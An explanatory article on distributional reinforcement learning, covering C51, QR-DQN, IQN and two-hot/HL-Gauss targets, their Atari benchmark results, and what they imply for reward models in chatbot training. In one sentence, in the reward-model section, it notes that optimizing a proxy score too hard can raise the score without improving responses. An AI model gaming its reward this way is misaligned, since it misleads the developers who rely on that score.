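# Why distributional reinforcement learning helped in games and what that implies for reward modeling

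## What value functions and reward models predict

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most algorithms predict the average total reward the agent will go on to collect, and the agent chooses its actions by that average. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the probability of each possible total. The idea dates back to the 1970s, and for most of its history researchers used it for particular purposes such as avoiding risk. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) applied it to Atari video games. Its agent ignored risk when choosing actions and outscored the comparable agents of the day.

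Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a network that scores responses by how well people would like them, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Standard reward models give each response one number, although the people who supply the data often disagree. Whether a reward model should predict a distribution instead depends partly on why predicting one helped in games.

### Returns, value functions and DQN

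At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward along with the next state. Its policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. In an Atari game, the state is a short run of recent screen images, the actions are joystick movements and button presses, and the reward is the change in score.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

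$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Because the game or the policy may involve chance, the return is a random quantity, and a value function predicts its mean:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The action-value function gives the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π afterwards. Expected RL refers to methods that learn only this mean.

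Under the Bellman equation, the value of an action equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of what comes next. Q-learning turns this recursion into a training rule, so an agent can learn from a single step without waiting for the game to end. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) combined Q-learning with a deep neural network. The resulting deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four screen frames as input and predicts a value for each available action. It beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games tested, using the same settings for every game.

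DQN learns from stored steps of play, each consisting of a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*. For each stored step the algorithm computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error between *y* and the current prediction *Q(s, a; θ)*. Averaged over many steps, this is the mean squared error (MSE). The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of an older copy of the network. In the later, standard version of DQN, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) sets out, the algorithm refreshes this copy at regular intervals and holds it still in between.

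Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the copy predicts values of 4, 5 and 2 for the three actions possible in the next state. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Only the 1 comes from the game. The other 4.5 comes from the network's own estimate, so the target is called bootstrapped. If the refreshed copy later predicts 6 instead of 5, the target for the same step rises to 6.4, though nothing in the game has changed. DQN's targets are therefore non-stationary, changing as the network changes and the policy improves, whereas in supervised learning, as Mnih and colleagues point out, the targets are fixed before learning begins.

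The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action so that it keeps exploring. This rule is called ε-greedy.

### The return distribution

A value function predicts only the mean of the return. In a slightly simplified version of an example from Bellemare and colleagues' theoretical analysis, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 0, so a value function assigns them the same value even though their return distributions differ. An agent that maximizes the mean has no reason to prefer either action, but an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes chooses the first.

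The return distribution obeys a recursion of its own. Writing *Z(s, a)* for the random return,

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

where the *D* over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. DeepMind's *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the 2017 work from the AI company where its three authors were employed, illustrates the recursion with a train journey. The trip has three legs of five minutes, and on one day in five a breakdown adds fifteen. The mean is 18 minutes, but no trip ever takes 18 minutes: it takes 15 or 30. After the first leg, expected RL lowers its prediction from 18 to 13. A distributional method keeps both outcomes and lowers them to 10 and 25.

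The Atari emulator is deterministic, but returns still vary from the agent's point of view, partly because the screen doesn't show the emulator's full state. In Pong, the exact moment of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent cannot see, so the predicted distribution has two peaks just before a point. The agent's changing policy and errors in the network's approximation add to the spread. Bellemare and colleagues stress that the return distribution describes randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not the agent's uncertainty about that environment. For example, tossing a coin many times reduces uncertainty about whether it is fair, but each toss of a fair coin remains just as random.

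### Reward models and critics

A game has a built-in score, but a request such as "write a kind letter to my landlord" does not, so developers have to learn one from people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction. Developers add a small linear layer, called a scalar head, to a language model. The layer takes as input the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a response and outputs one number. The training data are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt *x*, a response *y_c* that an annotator chose, and a response *y_r* that the annotator rejected. Developers usually convert ratings on a scale into comparisons too.

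The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

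If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model puts the probability of the observed choice at about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result as 2 and 1, since only the difference counts. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, unlike a return in a game. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with the classes "first response better" and "second response better".

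The reward model's score then replaces the reward that a game would supply. The language model, now the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model. Lambert describes the score as a proxy objective, at best a stand-in for what people want, and optimizing it too hard can raise the score without improving the responses.

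Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in much of the early work on language models, adds another network, the critic, which is a value function for text. At each token, the critic predicts the score the policy will eventually get, minus any penalties still to come. In Lambert's example, a finished response scores 0.73, and the critic's prediction rises from 0.45 at an early token to 0.73 at the last. PPO credits the early token with the difference of 0.28, and the update makes that token more likely.

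The critic and the reward model are both language models with a scalar output, and developers often start the critic from the reward model's weights, but the two learn different things. A reward model learns to judge whole responses from human comparisons collected beforehand. A critic learns by regression on the results of the policy's own recent responses, so its targets shift whenever the policy does. Because the policy picks its tokens partly at random, the critic would have a range of returns to predict even if the reward model were perfect. Some newer algorithms drop the critic and compare several responses to the same prompt, but they still need a way to score each response.

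### A gain without a change in the decision rule

C51, the agent that Bellemare and colleagues built in 2017, kept most of DQN's design but changed the output layer and the loss. For each action, it outputs probabilities over 51 fixed values of the return. To act, it averages each distribution and applies the same ε-greedy rule as DQN to the averages. Across 57 games, its median score was 178% of the human baseline, against 79% for DQN.

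The spread of the distribution doesn't affect that choice of action. Two agents that predict the same mean for every action in every state will rank the actions identically. If C51 plays better, learning the distribution must have led the network to predict different, more useful means. Bellemare and colleagues called the difference surprising and looked for its cause in approximation, meaning that a network has to generalize across states because it cannot store a separate answer for each one.

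They offered several possible reasons. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, condensed these to three:

- Reduced chattering. When two actions have nearly equal values, small errors can make the policy flip back and forth between them, and each flip moves the targets. Learning a distribution may average over the flips.
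- Improved optimization. A distribution may be a steadier target than a single number, and C51's softmax output, which turns raw network outputs into probabilities, may have a regularizing effect.
- Auxiliary tasks. Each of the 51 probabilities is an extra thing to predict, and the extra predictions may teach the network better features.

The 2017 list of possible explanations also included C51's fixed range of returns. C51 treats every return above 10 as 10, which simplifies the problem. But clipping DQN's values in a similar way made it worse in most games, so the fixed range is unlikely to explain the gain by itself.

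### What each explanation predicts

Chattering and the choice of loss both concern how training proceeds, so they can be grouped under optimization. Better features are a separate explanation. Sensitivity to risk is not on the 2017 list, but it is an obvious candidate because earlier research used return distributions to account for risk.

Risk sensitivity can only help an agent whose choices depend on the spread of returns. If it explained the gains, an agent that acts on the mean would not improve, but switching it to a rule such as "take the action with the best low quantile" would help, especially in games where chance matters. C51 contradicts the first prediction because it acts on the mean and still improved. The second was untested in 2017. DeepMind listed telling safe choices from risky ones as a possible use of the method, but left experiments with such rules for later.

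If the auxiliary-task explanation is right, predicting the distribution helps by improving the layers that all the predictions share. The gain should then disappear if the features are fixed in advance, or if the values are stored in a table with one entry per state and action. It should remain if the network predicts the distribution as a side output but still picks actions using an ordinary mean trained with MSE. The features should also differ measurably from those of a network trained only to predict the mean, and a new value function trained on top of them should learn faster. The explanation is plausible for games with rare rewards, because a reward that is almost always zero gives the network little to learn from. C51 did notably well on two such games, Venture and Private Eye.

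The optimization explanation attributes the benefit to the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights. Under squared error, the gradient grows with the error, so a miss of 400 points produces a gradient a hundred times as large as a miss of 4. DQN already limited this problem by clipping every reward to +1, 0 or −1. With cross-entropy over a fixed set of bins, the gradient on each raw output stays between −1 and 1. If this explanation is right, learning the return distribution is unnecessary. Spreading DQN's single-number target over a few neighboring bins and training with cross-entropy could keep most of the gain. A distribution learned with a loss closer to squared error should do no better than DQN.

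Researchers disagree about how much of the success of distributional algorithms comes from their loss function. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a cross-entropy loss for its critic, citing work that credits the success of many distributional algorithms to that loss and the stable gradients it produces. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that a better-behaved loss could not be the whole reason for C51's performance. QR-DQN, the agent from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), is a useful test case because it learns quantiles of the return without using cross-entropy.

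More than one explanation may hold, and the optimization and auxiliary-task explanations are hard to separate because both involve the training of a deep network. Which explanations hold matters for reward models because their training differs from DQN's in the respects these explanations depend on. A critic is closer to the game column of the table below, since its targets are numbers that change during training.

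| | Value function in a game (DQN) | Reward model (Bradley–Terry) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Numbers: rewards from the game | Comparisons between responses |
| Targets | Bootstrapped, and moving during training | Fixed human choices |
| Usual loss | MSE | Cross-entropy on a difference in scores |
| Source of spread | Chance in the environment, including what the screen hides, and in the agent's own actions | Disagreement among people, often from hidden context such as who the annotator is |
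| Use of the prediction | Choosing the next action | Training a separate policy |

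## How the distributional algorithms learn

C51, QR-DQN and their successors all learn from the distributional Bellman equation, the recursion $Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(s',a')$ given earlier. The reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on may all be random. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

Each algorithm treats the right-hand side as a target and moves its prediction for (*s*, *a*) towards it. An exact version would need the probability of every possible next state and a way to store distributions of any shape. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) lists four approximations that practical algorithms make instead. The algorithms store only distributions of a certain kind, work from one observed step at a time, convert the target back into the kind they can store,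 and take a gradient step on some loss. The agents below differ mainly in which distributions they can store and which loss they use.

### C51: fixed values, learned probabilities

C51's 51 fixed values, or bins, run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4, and the network learns the probability of each. In the procedure that Bellemare and colleagues set out, training on a stored step (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) goes as follows:

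1. Average the predicted distribution of every action in *s′* and pick the action with the highest mean. As in DQN, an older copy of the network supplies the next-state predictions.
2. Multiply the value of each bin by γ and add *r*. Each value keeps its probability as it moves. A value that would leave the range stops at the end of it.
3. The moved values rarely coincide with the bins, so split the probability of each one between the two bins on either side. This is the projection step.
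4. Compute the cross-entropy between the projected target and the probabilities that the network currently predicts for (*s*, *a*), and adjust the weights to reduce it.

In the third step the nearer bin gets the larger share. For a value *y* between neighboring bins $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$, the shares are

$$w_i = \frac{z_{i+1}-y}{z_{i+1}-z_i}, \qquad w_{i+1} = \frac{y-z_i}{z_{i+1}-z_i}$$

Lyle and colleagues call this rule the Cramér projection and prove that it leaves the mean unchanged if every moved value lies within the range of the bins.

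In a small example with three bins, at 0, 5 and 10, the reward is 1 and the discount is 0.9. The best next action has probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 on these bins, so the agent predicts a return of either 0 or 10 from the next state, with equal chances.

| Bin value in the next state | Probability | Value after the move (1 + 0.9*z*) | Goes to bin 0 | Goes to bin 5 | Goes to bin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
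| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Target | | | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The value 1 lies a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four fifths of its probability go to bin 0 and one fifth to bin 5. The mean of the target is 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, the same as the mean of the moved values 1 and 10. The variance rises from 20.25 to 22.25 because the projection spreads a single value over two bins. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a trade-off in C51, which preserves the mean but overestimates the variance.

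The C51 pseudo-code that Bellemare and colleagues printed loses probability when a value lands exactly on a bin, as 10 does here. It rounds the value's position down and up to find two neighbors, gets the same bin twice, and gives it zero weight each time. An implementation that follows it would lose half the probability in the example. The formula in the paper's main text handles this case correctly.

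### Why the 2017 theory did not match C51's loss

The theory in the 2017 paper is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If half of the probability has to move by 4 points, the 1-Wasserstein distance, the simplest form, is 2. More generally, the *p*-Wasserstein distance compares the quantiles of two distributions, and a larger *p* gives more weight to the biggest gaps.

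Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman update is a contraction in the largest Wasserstein distance across states and actions. Applying the exact update to two sets of predictions, each with one distribution for every state and action, shrinks this distance between them to at most γ times what it was, where γ is the discount factor. Repeated updates therefore move any starting prediction towards the true return distribution. For example, two predictions that are certain, one of 4 and one of 6, are 2 apart. If γ is 0.9, discounting brings them to 1.8 apart, and adding the same reward to both leaves that gap unchanged.

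C51 trains with cross-entropy. For a given target, cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two distributions give each outcome and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If the true return is 10, a C51 network that puts nearly all its probability on 0 can have the same loss as one that puts it on 5. If one distribution puts all its probability on 4 and another puts it all on 6, the KL divergence between them is infinite. It remains infinite after they move closer together, so the Bellman update is not a contraction in KL divergence.

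The obvious remedy would be to use the Wasserstein distance as the loss, but an agent sees one outcome at a time, and single outcomes give that loss the wrong minimum. Suppose a return is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the network has to learn the probability μ of a 1. When the outcome is 1, the 1-Wasserstein distance from the prediction is 1 − μ. When it is 0, the distance is μ. The average loss is

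$$0.3(1-\mu) + 0.7\mu = 0.3 + 0.4\mu$$

which is lowest at μ = 0. The network would learn that a 1 never happens. The average cross-entropy is lowest at the correct value, 0.3.

C51 thus trained on a loss that had no convergence proof, because the distance that had one could not be used for training. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* says this gap between theory and practice makes C51's good performance hard to explain.

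A third distance closes part of the gap. The Cramér distance compares cumulative distribution functions, where *F*(*x*) is the probability of an outcome of *x* or less:

$$\ell_2(P,Q) = \sqrt{\int \big(F_P(x)-F_Q(x)\big)^2\,dx}$$

The Cramér distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are, as the Wasserstein distance does, and gives correct gradients from single outcomes, as the KL divergence does. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proposed using it in machine learning for these reasons. In the example above, the squared Cramér distance is (1 − μ)² after an outcome of 1 and μ² after an outcome of 0, and its average is lowest at μ = 0.3.

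C51's designers introduced its projection as a practical device, but it also picks the distribution on the bins that is closest to the moved one in Cramér distance. Rowland and colleagues showed that the Bellman update generally stops being a contraction in *p*-Wasserstein distance for *p* above 1 once the projection is added, but that the combined update is a contraction in Cramér distance. Repeating it therefore leads to a single fixed point. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) summarizes these results and says that this point is not exactly the true return distribution, but that adding bins can bring it arbitrarily close.

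Rowland and colleagues also proved convergence when the agent learns from sampled steps, but only for values stored in a table. C51, however, uses a deep network and mixes two measures, since its projection minimizes the Cramér distance and its gradient step reduces the KL divergence. A 2025 conference paper, cited in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026), addresses the convergence of categorical methods under KL divergence.

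The contraction result is also limited to a fixed policy, whereas C51 keeps changing its policy to choose the action with the highest mean. Under that rule the means still converge to the optimal values, but the distributions may not. In the earlier example of a certain 0 against an even chance of +1 or −1, the means tie, so the agent's choice can alternate from one update to the next. The distribution it predicts for the preceding step then alternates too, while the mean stays at 0. Bellemare and colleagues gave examples of this kind, which led them to conjecture that C51 reduces chattering.

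### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned values

QR-DQN reverses C51's approach by fixing the probabilities and learning the values. For each action, the network outputs *N* values, each with probability 1/*N*. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* sets *N* to 200. The values can lie anywhere, so nobody has to choose a range of returns in advance. The algorithm also doesn't have to project the target onto bins. It multiplies the next-state values by γ, adds the reward, and uses the results directly.

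Each output estimates a quantile, the value that the return stays below with a given probability. With four outputs, each represents a quarter of the distribution, and the probability levels are the midpoints of those quarters, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The value at each midpoint has the smallest total distance to the other values in that quarter. Using the midpoints therefore minimizes the 1-Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and its *N*-value summary.

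The quantile summary can shift the mean, unlike C51's projection. The train journey described earlier takes 15 minutes four times out of five and 30 minutes otherwise, so its mean is 18. Five quantiles represent it as 15, 15, 15, 15 and 30, which keeps the mean at 18, but four represent it as 15, 15, 15 and 30, which raises the mean to 18.75. With 200 quantiles, such errors are usually small.

To learn a quantile, the algorithm needs a loss that treats errors in the two directions differently. Write *u* for the target minus the prediction, so that *u* is positive when the prediction is too low. The quantile loss at level τ is

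$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction that is 1 too low and 0.1 for a prediction that is 1 too high. This difference pushes the prediction up until only 10% of the targets lie above it. There, the upward pushes from 10% of the targets, each with weight 0.9, balance the downward pushes from the other 90%, each with weight 0.1. The QR-DQN paper gives the correct formula but swaps the two weights in the sentence that describes it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) correctly states that positive errors weigh more at higher levels.

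The example from the last table works for QR-DQN too. With two outputs, the levels are 0.25 and 0.75. The next-state values are 0 and 10, so the targets are 1 and 10. Suppose the network currently predicts 2 at the lower level and 6 at the upper one. The algorithm compares each prediction with each target:

- At level 0.25, the target of 1 pulls the prediction down with weight 0.75, and the target of 10 pulls it up with weight 0.25. The prediction falls towards 1.
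- At level 0.75 the weights are the other way round, and the prediction rises towards 10.

The two predictions settle at 1 and 10. Their mean is 5.5, as with C51.

The quantile loss has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from one constant to another. The designers suspected that this might limit a deep network's performance, so they also tried a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss, which behaves like a lopsided squared error for misses smaller than 1. With smoothing, the predictions in the example would settle at about 1.33 and 9.67, which are not exact quantiles, although their mean is still 5.5.

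QR-DQN's smoothed loss is closely related to DQN's loss. The standard version of DQN clips the gradient of its squared error, which amounts to using an ordinary Huber loss. With a single output at level 0.5, the quantile Huber loss is exactly half of that. But QR-DQN also replaced RMSProp, the rule DQN used to turn gradients into weight changes, with Adam. Comparing the two agents' scores therefore tests the combined effect of learning a distribution and changing the update rule.

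QR-DQN uses quantile regression to reduce the 1-Wasserstein distance to its target. This avoids the faulty gradients described above because the quantile loss is minimized at the correct quantiles even when the agent sees one outcome at a time. The paper also proves that the Bellman update followed by the quantile summary is a contraction in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest gap between any two matching quantiles. The proof again assumes a fixed policy.

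A small experiment tested whether the method learns the correct distribution of returns. The agent crossed a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, with a northward wind and a one-in-ten chance at each step of moving in a random direction. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before. The distribution of returns from the start had several separate peaks. The researchers measured the true distribution by running a fixed policy 1,000 times, then trained a 32-quantile learner and an ordinary value learner on 10,000 episodes of that policy. Both learned the correct mean, and the quantile learner's distribution also approached the true one in 1-Wasserstein distance.

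### IQN: the probability level as an input

QR-DQN learns a fixed list of quantiles, while the implicit quantile network (IQN) of Dabney and colleagues can estimate any quantile. IQN takes a level τ between 0 and 1 along with the screen images and outputs an estimate of the return's τ-quantile for each action.

To take τ as an input, the network evaluates 64 cosine waves of different frequencies at τ and passes the values through a small learned layer. This produces a list of numbers as long as the list of features that the network extracts from the images. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the remaining layers are the same as in DQN. Multiplication forces τ and the image features to interact, which mattered to the designers because few layers remain after that point.

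For each stored step, the algorithm draws *N* random levels for the prediction and *N′* random levels for the target. In the running example, a draw of 0.3 gives a next-state value of 0 and a target of 1, while a draw of 0.8 gives a next-state value of 10 and a target of 10. The algorithm then applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair of prediction and target, as QR-DQN does. To choose an action, the agent averages the outputs for 32 randomly drawn levels. Drawing the levels unevenly, for example only from the low end, makes the agent sensitive to risk.

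IQN, like QR-DQN, is designed to make the Wasserstein distance to the target distribution small. How finely it can represent that distribution is limited by the size of the network and the amount of training, rather than by the number of outputs. The tradeoff is that IQN estimates an action's value from a random sample of quantile levels. Dabney and colleagues left open whether QR-DQN's contraction proof extends to IQN.

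They also used *N* to test the auxiliary-task explanation. If distributional agents improve because each update trains many predictions at once, IQN should perform about as well as DQN when *N* is 1. They varied *N* and *N′* from 1 to 64 on six Atari games. Larger values of *N* made early learning much faster, but even with both set to 1, the agent eventually reached about three times DQN's score, which surprised them. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, in which the benefit comes from the number of loss terms in each update. A broader version could still be true, because the single quantile level changes from one update to the next and the network still has to learn the whole range of quantiles over the course of training.

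### Two-hot and HL-Gauss: a categorical head without a return distribution

C51 combined a classification loss with a predicted return distribution. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that use the classification loss without predicting the return distribution. The network keeps a categorical head, an output layer like C51's that gives probabilities over fixed bins, and the predicted value is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities. The target, however, starts out as the single number that DQN uses.

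Cross-entropy requires target probabilities, so the algorithm has to turn that number into a distribution over the bins. The crudest way is to round it to the nearest bin, which on the three-bin grid would change 5.5 to 5. The next bootstrapped target would include the error, and such errors would build up from state to state.

A two-hot target avoids the rounding by splitting the probability between the two bins on either side. It splits it as the Cramér projection does, but for one value instead of many. In the running example, the next state's mean is 5, so the scalar target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. This is a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, so the two-hot target puts 0.9 on bin 5 and 0.1 on bin 10, with a mean of exactly 5.5. The preprint of *Stop Regressing* appears to swap the two shares, both in its formula for this target and in its formula for C51's projection. Taken literally, the two-hot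 formula would put 0.1 on bin 5 and 0.9 on bin 10, for a mean of 9.5.

HL-Gauss, which builds on 2018 work by Imani and White, spreads the target over more bins than two-hot does. It centers a Gaussian curve on the target and gives each bin the area under the curve between its edges. The wider spread reflects that neighboring bins stand for similar values, which two-hot captures only for the two bins it uses. Farebrother and colleagues compare HL-Gauss to label smoothing, a standard classification technique that moves some probability from the correct class to the others.

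The width of the curve is a setting that someone has to choose. Farebrother and colleagues usually make its standard deviation 0.75 times the width of a bin, which spreads nearly all the probability over about six bins. With bins at every whole number, a target of 5.5 gives these probabilities:

| Bin | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.087 | 0.004 |

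Both rows have a mean of 5.5. HL-Gauss is less exact near the ends of the range, because part of the curve falls outside the bins. On the three-bin grid, its mean would be about 5.37 after rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

Both methods reduce the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities and a target whose shape the designer chose, not a distance to the return distribution. Suppose state A always leads to state B, where a coin flip decides between a final reward of 0 and one of 10, with no discounting. In B, the two-hot target is 0 half the time and 10 half the time, so the two-hot head learns to give them equal probability, as C51 does. In A, the target is the mean of B's prediction, so the two-hot head puts all its probability on 5, whereas C51 still gives 0 and 10 equal probability. The two-hot head can therefore learn the randomness in the next step, but not in later steps.

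With only two bins, C51 and two-hot are equivalent, because a distribution over two fixed values is fully determined by its mean. Bellemare and colleagues tried a two-bin network in 2017, with a single output per action, and called it the Bernoulli algorithm. It outscored DQN in three of the five games they used for tuning. Those gains did not come from learning the shape of the return distribution.

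Two-hot and HL-Gauss also apply more widely than C51. C51 builds its target from a predicted distribution for the next state, so it requires a next state. Two-hot and HL-Gauss need only a target number, so they would work for a critic or for a model that predicts ratings. They would not work for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because its training data contain no target numbers.

### Equal means, different updates

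In the three-bin example, C51's target is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and the two-hot target is (0, 0.9, 0.1). Both have a mean of 5.5, and both agents act on the mean. The targets still produce different updates because, with a softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient on each raw output is the predicted probability minus the target probability.

Suppose the network currently predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), with a mean of 4.5. Compared with this prediction, C51's target puts less probability in the middle and more at both ends, while the two-hot target puts more in the middle and less on bin 0. If each method adjusts the three raw outputs directly with a step size of 0.1, the two-hot target raises the mean from 4.5 to 4.52. C51's target lowers it to 4.48, away from 5.5, because bin 0 starts with twice the probability of bin 10, so raising its raw output has a larger effect at first. An ordinary value function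 trained with squared error would move straight towards 5.5.

Repeated steps would bring both means to 5.5 if the target stayed fixed. But bootstrapped targets change, and each intermediate mean can affect which action looks best in the next target.

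## Benchmark comparisons in games

Most of the evidence that learning a distribution improves play comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari 2600 games that run in an emulator. The main tests of C51, QR-DQN and IQN used the same 57 games. A separate network learned each game from 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at normal speed.

Since every game has its own scoring system, researchers convert raw scores to human-normalized scores:

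$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0% and a reference human player gets 100%. In Breakout, for example, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earns 30.5, so DQN's 385.5 points equal 1,333% and C51's 748 points equal 2,591%.

### C51, QR-DQN and IQN against DQN

Dabney and colleagues compiled the scores below in 2018, and the scores are no longer current. Each is the best result an agent reached in periodic tests during training. The number of seeds is the number of separate training runs. Rainbow, which the next part describes, combines C51 with five other improvements to DQN.

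| Agent | Mean over 57 games | Median over 57 games | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% | 5 |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% | 2 |

C51 outscored DQN on 50 games. Both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, and DQN won the other six: Battle Zone, Gravitar, Ice Hockey, Robotank, Skiing and Star Gunner. Most of these losses were narrow. The largest in normalized terms was on Robotank, where C51 scored 52.3 and DQN 63.9.

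QR-DQN looked better in its original evaluation than in the table. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* reported a mean of 915%, a median of 211%, and better scores than DQN on 54 games. In the table, which averages three seeds, QR-DQN's median lead over C51 falls from 33 points to 15.

The agents also had different strengths. C51's success on Venture and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, led Bellemare and colleagues to suggest that distributions help an agent learn from rare events. C51 scored 1,520 on Venture and 15,095 on Private Eye, but QR-DQN scored only 44 and 350. IQN scored 1,318 on Venture but only 200 on Private Eye in the one run for which Dabney and colleagues list scores by game. All three agents learn a distribution, so that alone cannot explain C51's success on Private Eye. C51's score there comes from only one run and may be due to luck.

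C51 also beat QR-DQN on a measure that counts only how far an agent falls short of human scores. The average shortfall was 0.141 for IQN, 0.152 for C51, 0.165 for QR-DQN and 0.334 for DQN. QR-DQN's higher mean and median therefore came from games it already played well.

Another test started each game from a position reached by a human player, which made it harder for agents to rely on familiar openings. C51's median fell to 125%, IQN's to 162% and DQN's to 68%. The ranking stayed the same, but C51's lead over DQN shrank from 99 points to 57.

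IQN is more directly comparable to QR-DQN than either agent is to DQN, because IQN kept QR-DQN's optimizer and most of its other settings. IQN needed 100 million frames to match what QR-DQN achieved in 200 million. How an agent represents the distribution therefore seems to matter, although IQN's network also differs slightly from QR-DQN's.

### Removing the distribution from Rainbow

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined C51 with five other changes to DQN:

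- Double Q-learning reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values.
- Prioritized replay trains more often on the stored steps that the network predicts worst.
- Multi-step targets add up several actual rewards before relying on the network's own estimate.
- Dueling networks estimate the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.
- Noisy networks explore by adding learned noise to the weights.

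The full agent reached a median of 223%. The researchers then trained six more versions, each with one component missing. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step targets hurt performance most, and the full agent beat each of these two versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing the distributional component hurt the next most. The version without it performed about as well as the full agent for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind, mainly on games where the agents played near or above human level.

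On its own, C51 overtook a fully trained DQN on 45 of the 57 games within 50 million frames, but in Rainbow, predicting the return distribution brought no visible early benefit. The other components may have already supplied the early gains, or C51's fast start may have come partly from its optimizer, Adam, which every version of Rainbow used.

Because the optimizer stayed the same, this experiment isolates the effect of the distribution better than a comparison between C51 and DQN. But removing the distribution also replaced the cross-entropy loss and changed which stored steps the agent trained on. The distributional versions picked steps by their KL loss, while standard prioritized replay picks them by the error in the predicted mean.

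It also removed C51's cap on returns. Hessel and colleagues found that actual returns often exceeded 10, the top of C51's range, so the agent underestimated them. They suspected that this underestimation offsets Q-learning's usual overestimation, which would explain why removing double Q-learning made little difference. The cap may therefore have helped Rainbow, even though a similar cap made plain DQN worse in most games.

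A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents Rainbow's components as fixes for different weaknesses and says the distributional part enriches the learning target. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it would have given the same result if the benefit came from the loss or the cap.

### Why averages across games mislead

The paper on C51 first reported a mean normalized score of 1,010%. The correct figure was 701%. The whole difference came from Atlantis, where the researchers had let test episodes run past the usual 30-minute limit and got a score of 22,824%. With the limit in place, the score was a little over 5,000%. The correction did not change the median.

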